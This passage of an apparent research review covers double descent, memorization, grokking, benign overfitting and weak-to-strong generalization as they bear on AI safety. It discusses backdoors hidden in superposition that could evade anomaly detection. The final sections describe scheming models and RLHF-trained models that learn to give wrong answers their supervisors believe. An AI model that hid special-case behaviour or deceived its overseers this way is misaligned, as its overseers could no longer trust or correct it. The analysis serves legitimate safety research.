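Here ĥ is the direction of h, and the sum runs over all the training examples. When the examples form a polygon with T corners, each has D = 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions. The same formula applies to features. As T grew, the examples' shares shrank, and eventually the shares of five features jumped.

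If examples have no features in common, storing them this way and reconstructing them perfectly requires each h to have a squared length of 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T)). The required length grows from 1.2 for five examples to 2.3 for ten and 22.5 for 100, because neighbouring corners become hard to tell apart. In the experiments, the lengths peaked at around 30 examples and later fell rapidly.

The average test loss rose and then fell as the networks went from storing examples to storing features, which is sample-wise double descent. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found the same three regimes but at different dataset sizes, and nobody identified the cause of the difference. The middle regime began at about 700 examples in the original and 100 in his version. The networks learned features from about 5,000 examples in the original and 20,000 in his.

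The peak loss differed even more, from about 1.01 in the original to as high as 5,000 in Jermyn's runs. A network that always outputs zeros would have a loss of 1, because every input has length 1, so the original peak was only about 1% worse than outputting zeros. Storing five features out of 10,000 can't bring the loss far below 1 either. The change in the geometry is clear and reproducible, but the double descent in this two-neuron network is a small rise and fall in loss on a task the network can't do.

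Henighan and colleagues also found regions where extra data or a larger network increased the loss when they used more than two neurons. Longer training enlarged the bump, and a strong enough penalty on large weights removed it, as in ordinary deep networks. The correct output was the input itself, so there was no label noise. The unavoidable error that double descent requires came instead from compressing 10,000 features into so few numbers. Rylan Schaeffer says this work motivated the account of double descent in his tutorial.

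Jermyn tested two explanations for when the switch happens. If networks stop memorizing because the penalty on weights keeps the arrows short, a stronger penalty should make the switch come sooner, but the switch didn't move. If networks learn a feature once they have seen it in several combinations, the switch should depend on how often each feature occurs. Networks trained on features of very different frequencies all switched when each feature had appeared about ten times. For a feature with a frequency of 0.1%, that takes 10,000 examples, which is between the two observed values of 5,000 and 20,000. The match was looser in networks with more neurons.

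Hubinger attributed the second descent to training selecting a simpler model from among many that fit the data perfectly. In this experiment, the networks improved because the data became informative enough to reveal the features. With 100 examples, memorization is arguably the simpler solution, since it requires storing 100 items instead of 10,000.

### Special cases and backdoors

A language model that can recite text word for word could store each passage in its own neuron, but that would be wasteful. Because passages never occur at the same time, they are ideal for superposition, in which they share neurons. Henighan and colleagues studied how networks memorize because interpretability had made most of its progress on the parts that compute general rules. They found, encouragingly, that a network that looked disorganized when sorted by features was orderly when sorted by examples. They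 expected their theory to be too simple for real models. Schaeffer rejects the contrast between memorization and generalization, arguing that the same solution can do both.

Memorization also matters for safety because a model could memorize a harmful behaviour, like the one planted in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model reaches its answer by a different internal process than usual, even if the answer looks fine.

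Jermyn built a small case of this by repeating one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network stored that example and four general features, leaving out the fifth. With more than five repeated examples, it stored five of them and no features. Learning a feature helps on every example that contains it, and that number grows with the dataset, while memorizing an example helps with all its features but only on its own copies. A rough calculation suggests that the two benefits balance when the number of copies is proportional to T/N, where T is the dataset size and N is the number of features, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of copies needed. His results fit this rule for larger datasets, but smaller ones needed more copies than it predicts.

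Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, tried to find memorized cases in a real, if small, network, which classified MNIST digits with 512 hidden units. For each training image he calculated

D* = the maximum, over all directions v, of (v · h)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

where h is the list of hidden values for that image. D* is 1 if some direction responds to that image and no other. For example, if three images have hidden values (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the third has a D* of 1, because only it uses the second neuron, and the others have 1/2 each. In linear regression, the same quantity is called leverage, and it measures how strongly a data point pulls the fit towards its own label.

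The values always add up to at most the number of hidden units, so with 60,000 images the average is below 0.01. Olah found a few images with values almost 100 times the typical one, and they tended to be oddly written digits. He was tempted to conclude that the network had memorized them, though the evidence was far from conclusive. He also found it discouraging that superposition could hide a special case and make anomaly detection harder than people might think.

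### Hobbhahn's follow-up

Marius Hobbhahn's *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* (2023) extended earlier experiments using models that imitate three parts of a transformer: a layer that compresses many features into a smaller space, a block that expands them again, and the final layer that chooses the next token. Test loss showed double descent in all three. Hobbhahn hoped that understanding memorization would make backdoors easier to detect.

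Hobbhahn also reduced the number of features from 10,000 to 1,000 and made each one ten times as common, and the transition came exactly ten times earlier. He attributed this to the smaller number of features. Jermyn's results suggest that the features' higher frequency was responsible, but Hobbhahn's experiment can't separate the two effects because he changed both at once.

Hobbhahn found it harder to interpret a memorized solution than to find one. In the simplest networks, he could read the stored pairs of inputs and outputs straight from the weights, but he couldn't do this in slightly more complicated ones. In one case, a network with two hidden units fitted all 500 training examples but got every test example wrong. Its input weights formed a square, its hidden values a rose and its output weights a circle. He worked out how the rose and the circle produced the right answers, but not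 why the input weights formed a square, and he thought the case offered little general insight. He wasn't sure that any of his findings applied to actual transformers.

In a second post, *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, he tested D* and reproduced Olah's curve on MNIST. Networks trained from different random starts gave similar rankings of the images, with rank correlations above 0.87. But the curve looked almost the same in a network with random weights as in a trained one, and changing the weight penalty hardly affected it. He had expected the network's mistakes to cluster among the images it had failed to learn, but they did not.

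A commenter pointed out that a pattern already present before training can't be evidence of what training did. A natural explanation for the pattern is that an image with unusual pixels produces unusual hidden values even in a random network, so D* may mostly measure how odd an image is. D* would still help find strange inputs, but it isn't a test for memorization.

### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on problems such as division modulo 97, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The networks soon got every training problem right but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they got every new problem right too. Power and colleagues named this grokking and considered it distinct from double descent because the improvement comes far past the interpolation threshold.

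Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argued that both have the same cause. On their account, a network learns several patterns at different speeds, where a pattern is any mechanism for getting some of the examples right. The chance that a pattern classifies a training example correctly at time t is

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

which rises along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling γ, with b setting when it rises and α how steeply. Each pattern also has a fixed success rate on new examples. The network learns a heuristic quickly, and it generalizes well. Next it learns to overfit, which gets every training example right and generalizes badly. A third pattern is slow and generalizes well, and the network prefers it once it is available.

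The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The heuristic is right on 90% of the new examples it covers, overfitting is right on none, and the slow pattern is right on all. Where the heuristic and overfitting both cover an example, the test accuracy is the average of their accuracies, but the slow pattern overrides both. The two cases differ only in coverage. The heuristic covers 60% of examples in the first case and 2% in the second, while the slow pattern covers 90% in the first and 100% in the second.

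| Patterns learned so far | Training accuracy, first case | Test accuracy, first case | Training accuracy, second case | Test accuracy, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 60% | 54% | 2% | 2% |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 100% | 27% | 100% | 1% |
| All three | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The first case is epoch-wise double descent and the second is grokking. Davies and colleagues found that in the division task, the network first learned the heuristic that zero divided by anything is zero. This briefly lifted test accuracy above chance. Accuracy on the other problems then fell below chance as the network memorized its training set.

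They also claimed that making a network larger has a similar effect to training it for longer. If so, grokking should occur as size increases, and it did when they trained two-layer transformers of many widths on the same division task for up to 400,000 steps. Medium-sized networks fitted the training set but failed on new problems, while larger ones succeeded at both. As size increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the size where networks could just fit the training data, and fell again.

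The evidence for this second claim comes from one arithmetic task. The table shows that three patterns could produce both curves, but not that real networks contain those patterns. The model also has so many adjustable numbers that it could fit many other curves. It assumes that the network prefers the slow pattern, whereas Hubinger was trying to explain in 2019 why training should prefer a pattern that generalizes.

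### Small weights and the size of the dataset

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that grokking occurs as a network shifts towards whichever mechanism gives the same confidence with smaller weights. Training rewards a network for being more confident in its correct answers, which usually requires larger weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights, so the network gains by making this shift.

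Memorizing the training data takes more squared weight with every example, while a general rule takes the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule takes 300 units of squared weight and memorization takes 0.1 per example. The rule then takes less once there are more than 3,000 examples, so the network should eventually switch to it above that number and keep memorizing below it.

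Varma and colleagues derived two untested predictions. A network that has already grokked should forget the rule if it continues training on a much smaller dataset, and a network trained on a dataset near the critical size should end up with a mixture of both mechanisms. Both happened, and one network trained near the critical size stopped at 83% test accuracy. These tests are riskier than choosing patterns to match a known curve, so they are better evidence.

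The trade-off is the same as in the earlier maze example, except that simplicity here means small weights, not a short description.

### Does the explanation predict double descent?

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the idea to networks of different sizes by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Larger networks could memorize more and needed fewer examples to switch to the rule. For a small dataset, this predicts that as networks get larger, they will first learn part of the rule because they can't memorize everything, then memorize everything and lose the rule, and finally recover it. With enough data, the middle stage should disappear.

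With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new problems rose with network width, dropped to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and then rose again. The dip was shallower with 3,000 examples and absent with 4,000 or 5,000. Asking for the square of the sum makes the rule harder, which should raise the amount of data needed. With this harder rule and 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at width 24, as predicted.

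These experiments come closest to supporting Hubinger's claim that larger networks find more compressed solutions when the task is ordinary addition. With 3,000 examples, a network of width 32 learned the rule only partly, and one of width 64 learned it almost perfectly. But addition has a short exact rule, and that rule doesn't involve searching for ways to achieve a goal. When Huang and colleagues mixed in problems with random answers, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger before it learned to add. Language models also have to store many unrelated facts.

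Huang and colleagues described the proposed equivalence between size and training time as still unverified. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), work by Kumar and colleagues supports the other half of the theory, which concerns slowly learned patterns. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye tested the role of speed directly. They measured how long transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division, and how long they took to memorize an equally large set of random answers.

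Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorization became faster than generalization. Smaller networks generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set. Across ten versions of the task, the sizes predicted this way were in almost the same order as the sizes where grokking actually began, but about 48% larger. Memorization time depended mainly on the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. According to a fitted formula, memorization takes about 37 passes through the data when the data fills 10% of capacity and about 3,100 when it fills 50%.

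These results support the idea that learning speeds matter. A larger network memorizes much faster but generalizes only somewhat faster, which changes the order in which the two happen. This counts somewhat against the equivalence of size and time, under which a larger network would just move further along the same path. Song and Ye also predicted from their formulas that no network would grok consistently on versions of the task with a modulus above about 168. They found cases at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199, so the trend was right but the boundary was only approximate.

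### Grokking in a language model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten public checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components in every layer. They reported that grokking occurs, but separately for different groups of data. The loss on a group of training texts levelled off, and performance on related benchmark questions jumped later, with longer delays for harder groups. In between, the routes that different texts took through the network became more alike. They propose using these routes to monitor progress, since doing so takes little compute.

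The monitoring idea may be useful, but the result differs from the grokking that Power and colleagues described. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stable. They acknowledge that this can happen before the model has seen the text, which other studies would count as generalization. They also group benchmark questions by the stage of training at which the model began to answer them correctly, so the sorting partly produces the jump in accuracy at that stage. The model sees most of its data about once and has far too little capacity to fit it all, so the long period of perfect training accuracy that defines grokking never occurs.

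There is better evidence for superposition in large models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, among language models with internal representations of the same size, those with more superposition have lower loss. This result is about how performance improves with model size, and it doesn't show that language models switch from storing examples to storing features.

### What came of it for safety

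Henighan's and Davies's groups made much smaller claims than Hubinger had. His argument depended on double descent revealing a bias that would still operate in powerful future systems. The two groups only had to explain a curve that they could produce, alter and remove in a small network, so they would discover a wrong explanation in their next experiment.

The gains for safety were also small. The most practical proposal was to use D* to find memorized cases, but Hobbhahn's tests left it unclear what D* measures. The proposal does not seem to have led to a working method for detecting backdoors in large models. Jermyn's network with one repeated example is still useful for showing how a general mechanism and a hidden special case can share the same neurons.

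Davies and colleagues hoped for something broader, a theory that could predict when a network will acquire a capability, or whether training it to win its operator's approval will eventually teach it to deceive. They warned that the same theory could speed up dangerous capabilities. They tentatively argued for pursuing it anyway, because people can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better, but may need that understanding to make it safe. Hobbhahn had a similar worry about his idea of estimating how many concepts a network can store, and was unsure whether to pursue it. As of May 2026, the newest posts on the Alignment Forum's page about double descent were his first post and a summary of the Anthropic paper, both about three years old.

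## When is overfitting benign, and does that help weak supervisors?

In the interpretability experiments, small networks could store memorized examples alongside general features. For linear regression, a theorem describes where a model can put memorized noise and how much harm it does there. Theorists have since used the same mathematics to study the alignment problem of how a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model.

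### Where the noise hides

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the true weights. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. In the earlier table of errors, every direction varied equally, but real data often vary a lot in a few directions and a little in many others. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be these variances, from largest to smallest. Two quantities, both of which Bartlett's group calls effective ranks, describe the variances that remain after the k largest:

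rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + ...) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + ...)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + ...)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both effective ranks equal the number of those directions. If four directions remain, with variances of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, rₖ is 1.3 and Rₖ is about 1.6, so both are below two.

With n training examples and label noise of variance s², as before, let k be the smallest number for which rₖ is at least some constant times n. If k is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds an error of about

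s² (k/n + n/Rₖ)

where "about" means up to constant factors. Otherwise, the noise adds at least a fixed share of s². The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k weights from n examples. The second is the cost of fitting the noise with all the other directions, and it is small only if there are far more of them than examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001 each. Then k is 10, and R₁₀ is a million. The noise adds about s² × (10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000) = 0.011s², even though the model fits every noisy label exactly.

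The model can do this because the weak components of different training inputs are nearly orthogonal. The squares of one input's million weak components add up to about 10. When we multiply the corresponding weak components of two different inputs, the products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.01 in size. Suppose noise raised one label by 1. The model can fit that error by adding a tenth of the input's weak components to its weights. This raises the prediction for that input by 10/10 = 1 but changes the prediction for a new input by only about 0.01/10 = 0.001. A thousand such changes with random signs add up to about 0.03s, and the square of that is the 0.001s² in the second term.

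Noise fitted in the strong directions makes predictions worse, because new inputs vary in those directions too. It accounts for the other 0.01s². The weak directions also help keep the weights on the strong ones accurate, because they act like a penalty of λ = 10 in ridge regression. The strong weights end up at about 1,000/1,010, or 99%, of their true values, so the model loses little of the signal.

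The result in this example depends on both the number of weak directions and their total variance. If 10,000 weak directions had the same total variance, the noise would add about 0.11s², ten times as much. If the million weak directions had a total variance of 1,000 instead of 10, they would act like a penalty of 1,000, and the strong weights would end up at half their true values. The theorem bounds this loss separately, and the bound is small if the variances add up to much less than n times the largest one.

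These requirements are hard to meet together, since the weak variances must be numerous and similar in size but have a small total. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, overfitting is benign only for a narrow range of patterns. For example, it is benign if the variances shrink like 1/(k ln² k), but not if they shrink like 1/k². The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

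It is unclear how far this carries over to neural networks. The closest link is that very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that even these networks break the theorem's assumption that the inputs are built from independent components. The choice of perfect fit also matters. Most of the theory concerns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that for other measures of size, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

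### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Overfitting can fall between harmless and disastrous. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It fits every training label exactly, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, it copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, however much data it has.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) calls this tempered overfitting. The paper classifies training methods by their test error as the training set grows without limit.

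| Class | Test error in classification, with unlimited data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best achievable | Networks with early stopping; ridge regression with a suitable penalty |
| Tempered | Worse than the best achievable, better than guessing | Nearest neighbour; networks trained until they fit every label |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing | Regression at the double descent peak |

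"Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic" classes any method that reaches the best achievable error as benign, even if it never fits the noise. Networks with early stopping are benign in this sense, but they don't fit the noise, so they are not cases of the benign overfitting that Bartlett's theorem describes.

Mallinar and colleagues calculated which class applies to kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite set of features. If the variances of the features shrink like 1/iᵅ for some α greater than 1, and there is no penalty on the weights, the test error approaches αs², where s² is the unavoidable error. The derivation uses approximations from physics, but its results closely matched simulations. In a common model of very wide networks, α is (d + 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the inputs. The excess error is then s²/d, which is 10% of s² for ten dimensions and 1%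 for 100. Tempered overfitting can therefore look almost benign when the inputs have many dimensions.

Overfitting did more harm in their experiments with real networks. They flipped some of the training labels on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles until it fitted every label. Its error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels, and a larger training set did not remove the error. Across their classification experiments, the test error seemed to approach the share of flipped labels, as it did for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Early stopping brought the networks much closer to the best achievable error.

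They also followed a simple network through training on a task whose correct answer was always 1, plus noise. The network soon predicted almost as well as possible. Its test error started to rise when its training error fell below the noise level, since it could then reduce training error further only by fitting noise. The test error later settled at a higher value.

This result is compatible with the theorem about benign overfitting because the two concern different limits. Mallinar and colleagues keep the input dimension fixed as they add examples, while most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the dimension exceeds the number of examples or grows along with it. Their experiments used datasets of moderate size at most, and they leave open whether some networks overfit benignly on other tasks. On current evidence, though, "tempered" is more accurate than "benign" for ordinary image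 classifiers trained until they fit every wrong label.

### What average test error misses

Overfitting is called benign when it adds little to the average error on new inputs from the same source, but the model can still be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to its inputs. In the example with a million weak directions, fitting the noise added only about 0.011s² to the average error, but it left the model with many small weights on those directions. The squares of these weights add up to about 100s², so together they form a vector of length about 10s. An attacker who moves an input by 0.1 in the direction of this vector changes the prediction by 10s × 0.1 = s, as much as a typical label error. A typical input has a length of about 4.5, so this moves it by only about 2%. If the true weights have length 1, the same movement could change the correct answer by at most 0.1. Random new inputs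 almost never line up with the weights this way, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem.

Using more examples makes the model more vulnerable to attack. With the same weak directions, four times as many examples would double the length of the weights that fit the noise. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a general result of this kind, that benign overfitting of noise makes the error under attack explode even though the true function is robust to the same attacks.

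Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, had shown something similar for classifiers. They define adversarial error as the share of inputs for which some small change produces a wrong answer. Their theorem applies to any classifier that fits all the training labels, if much of the data falls into a limited number of clusters, each belonging to one class.

Suppose there are 100 equally common clusters and 1% of the training labels are wrong. The theorem's formula gives (100/0.01) × ln(100/0.05), or about 76,000, as enough examples for a 95% chance that every cluster contains at least one wrong label. A classifier that fits all the examples then has a wrong answer inside every cluster, so an attacker who can move an input by the width of a cluster can get any input misclassified. But the classifier's average test error may still be zero, because it could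 be right everywhere except at about 760 isolated points, which a new input would practically never hit.

Sanyal and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial error increased with label noise among networks that had fitted all their training labels, as the theory predicts. They also found wrong labels in the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Networks trained to resist attacks didn't fit some of these labels, but they also didn't fit some unusual examples with correct labels. Such training apparently can't distinguish a rare kind of dog from a cat mislabelled as a dog, which may partly explain why it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images.

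Wrong labels only partly explain adversarial errors. Sanyal's group reports that cleaning the labels doesn't make a network robust, and that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem for random wrong labels, but its experiments suggest that the mistakes people make when labelling data do less harm than random ones.

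A model with low average error can also do badly on a particular group of people or cases. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied data with a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually predicts the label but has no real connection with it. They found that making a model larger, well beyond the size needed to reach zero training error, can increase the error on minority groups while reducing the average error. They attribute this to an inductive bias towards memorizing as few examples as possible.

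For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of boats and other objects. The background gives the right answer for 950 of them, because boats are usually on water, and the object's shape gives the right answer for 900. A model that relies on the background has to memorize 50 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorize 100, so a bias towards memorizing less favours the background. On new photographs, the background rule is wrong only 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the shape rule, but it is wrong about every boat on land.

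Sagawa and colleagues found that giving the 50 exceptions more weight in training does not solve the problem for overparameterized models, probably because a model that fits every example has no remaining error to weight. Removing ordinary examples worked better. If we keep only 50 of the 950 ordinary photographs, the background rule has 50 exceptions in 100 photographs and the shape rule has about 10, so the bias now favours shape. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between relying less on a spurious pattern and having a low test error on data from the same source as the training data. A developer who looks only at average test error may therefore choose the model that relies on the spurious pattern.

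### A weak model as supervisor

Benign overfitting became relevant to alignment through the question of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers currently train models partly on human judgements, which works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But people may not be able to judge a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman system, so some of their labels would be wrong. Researchers hope that a capable model trained on imperfect labels would work out what the supervisors meant instead of copying their mistakes.

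At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested an analogous case by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy of the larger model that they had fine-tuned on correct labels. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

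(student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%. The student trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that only imitates its supervisor recovers none of it.

Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer.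 Students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align chatbots, and Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Changes to the training method improved some of these results, but none worked in every setting. On the language tasks, one change was to add a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differ from its supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped.

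The students also overfitted. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen the whole training set once. Since it had seen each example at most once, it could not have been memorizing repeated examples, so it was learning the patterns in its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose when to stop training, the recovered share on the language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. Real supervisors could not do this, because they would not have the correct answers.

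In Bartlett's theorem, the noise is random and each label error has to be fitted separately. But a weak supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, which more examples make easier to learn. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match its supervisor should recover none of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels.

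### Which mistakes a student copies

They tested how much the pattern of mistakes matters by changing the mistakes while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier that used all the features in a language model's internal representation, and its supervisor used only some of them. The student could therefore represent the supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor despite having more information. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

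In another test, they added the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could imitate the supervisor just by copying. The average share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to less than 5%, though the term still helped on several tasks.

These experiments matter because the main results depend on students being bad at imitation. Burns and colleagues found, to their surprise, that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones. They warn that superhuman models may be very good at predicting what people will say, particularly if they learned from human text. Their results may therefore be too optimistic. They also suspect that the language tasks were easier because similar questions appeared in the pretraining text.

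To address this second worry, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore closed about 42% of the gap between its supervisor and the model trained on correct labels, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation for students outperforming their supervisors.

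### Learning from labels that are almost random

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) prove, under four main assumptions, that a student can outperform its supervisor in a simple setting. Both models are minimum-norm linear classifiers that fit all their training labels. The supervisor learns from n correct labels and then labels a larger number, m, of new examples for the student.

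1. The features are Gaussian and come in two levels, with a few important directions that vary a lot and a huge number that vary little.
2. The correct label depends on only one of the important directions.
3. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, and the important directions stand out less in them.
4. There are more features than training examples, so both models are overparameterized.

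The third assumption makes the problem hard, because the student could copy the supervisor exactly. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards chance (50%), but the student's accuracy approaches 100% if it gets enough of the supervisor's labels. With too few, the student's accuracy also falls towards 50%.

The sizes in the theorem are powers of n. One choice that meets its conditions gives the student n³ features, the supervisor n² features, and both of them √n important directions. For n = 100, the student has a million features, the supervisor has 10,000, and there are ten important directions. We can set the remaining two powers so that, at this size, each important direction has about 1,600 times the variance of an ordinary one in the student's features but only about six times in the supervisor's. The theorem then predicts that the student fails if the number of labels,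 m, grows more slowly than n^1.1, and succeeds if m grows faster than n^1.1 but no faster than n^1.4. At n = 100, n^1.1 is about 160 labels and n^1.4 is about 630.

The numbers only indicate the scale, since the theorem is about the limit and ignores constants. The supervisor's accuracy also falls slowly as n grows. Wu and Sahai's formula, with constants set to 1, gives about 62% at n = 100 and 52% at n = 1,000,000. The student in this example could also have learned directly from the 100 correct labels, although in other settings it would have failed with those and succeeded with the supervisor's.

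The explanation is similar to the one for noise in linear regression. The supervisor's labels contain a little truth and a lot of error, which comes mostly from the supervisor's weights on thousands of unimportant features. The truth lies along a direction that stands out in the student's features, so the student can express it with little weight, and evidence for it accumulates across the labels. The student fits the errors with its unimportant features, where they have little effect on its predictions on new inputs.

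The student improves on its supervisor because it has better features. Wu and Sahai confirm this by showing that a student can't learn from a failing supervisor if the two have identical features. In their simulations with n = 50, a student trained by a supervisor that did little better than guessing improved steadily as the number of labels increased.

Wu and Sahai connect their setting to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a pretrained model's weights only a little, the model behaves almost like a linear one whose features come from pretraining. This is a reasonable idealization, and large language models are most likely to be overparameterized during fine-tuning. But in OpenAI's experiments, students did not jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. Wu and Sahai attribute this partly to finite data and partly to their second assumption, since in practice the true label rarely lines up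 with a single important direction.

### When the supervisor's mistakes are systematic

The theorem covers mistakes that are systematic in the sense that the supervisor follows a fixed rule and would make the same mistake on the same input every time. The student could learn this rule, but it doesn't because the rule's errors depend on features that are unimportant to the student.

People's mistakes may not be like this. Suppose two supervisors are each right 85% of the time. The first makes mistakes because of many small quirks, scattered over thousands of features that the student barely uses. The second scores an answer by how correct it is plus half of how confident it sounds. If these two qualities are independent and vary equally, the formula in the proof gives the second supervisor an accuracy of 1/2 + arctan(2)/π, or about 85%. If the student represents confidence as prominently as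 correctness, it will learn to score answers on both, and extra labels will only make it match the second supervisor more closely, so it will also be right about 85% of the time.

Wu and Sahai expect, but do not prove, that a student with enough labels could learn to imitate its supervisor, which they call weak imitation. They suggest that this would happen if the supervisor put most of its weight on a direction that had a third, intermediate level of importance in the student's features. They think the student could still succeed over some range of conditions, which would narrow as the misleading direction became more important to the student.

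*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general condition, and describes Wu and Sahai's result as covering one specific data distribution. However closely a student fits its supervisor's labels, it can still do well if its main internal representations overlap little with the part of the labels that the supervisor's representations miss. In the example, the student's main representations pick up very little of the first supervisor's errors and nearly all of the second's. OpenAI's experiments with different kinds of mistakes are consistent with this, since random errors did little damage and easily imitated ones did a lot.

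Other theoretical work also makes success depend on the supervisor's errors and the amount of data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) considers small neural networks trained on few examples, and finds that overfitting is benign or harmful depending on the size of

n p² v⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

where n is the number of the supervisor's labels, p the share of examples that contain a certain signal, v the strength of that signal, σ² the variance of the noise and d the input dimension. Doubling the strength of the signal helps as much as having 16 times as many labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is more cautious about supervisors. It concludes that the weak model must itself generalize well and have a realistic sense of its own uncertainty, and that the student should not train too long on its labels. This differs from Wu and Sahai's result, in which the supervisor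 is nearly useless and the student fits every label, but their result needs a very specific kind of data.

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites others based on bias and variance, transfer learning, and random-feature networks.

### When the student causes the mistakes

These results don't cover a supervisor whose mistakes are caused by the model it supervises. In Wu and Sahai's procedure, the supervisor trains on correct labels and then labels examples drawn from a fixed distribution. The student can't influence which examples the supervisor gets or how it labels them.

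Reinforcement learning from human feedback removes this separation, because the supervisor judges answers that the student wrote. Suppose a person judges correctly except when a wrong answer sounds authoritative, and 5% of the model's answers are like this at first. The person is right 95% of the time. Training rewards these wrong answers along with the good ones, so the model may write more of them. If their share rises to 50%, the person is right only half the time, even though their judgment hasn't changed.

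The theorem allows a supervisor that is barely better than chance, so falling accuracy alone would not stop it from applying. The problem is the kind of mistake the supervisor makes. If a student has learned to cause an error, it can represent that error, and its training has probably made the error prominent. Under these conditions, a student copies its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues did not test this case, because they studied how well a model predicts preferences and left out the reinforcement learning step. They list as future work a test of whether their trained judges stay accurate when another model optimizes against them.

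A schemer could make mistakes on purpose by giving the answer its supervisor would believe instead of the right one. The student in the proof cannot do this, because it is the smallest-norm set of weights that fits its labels. Burns et al. explicitly make a corresponding assumption in their plan for using weak supervision to align superhuman models, which is that pretrained models have no long-term goals and so are not schemers to begin with. They say this still needs checking.
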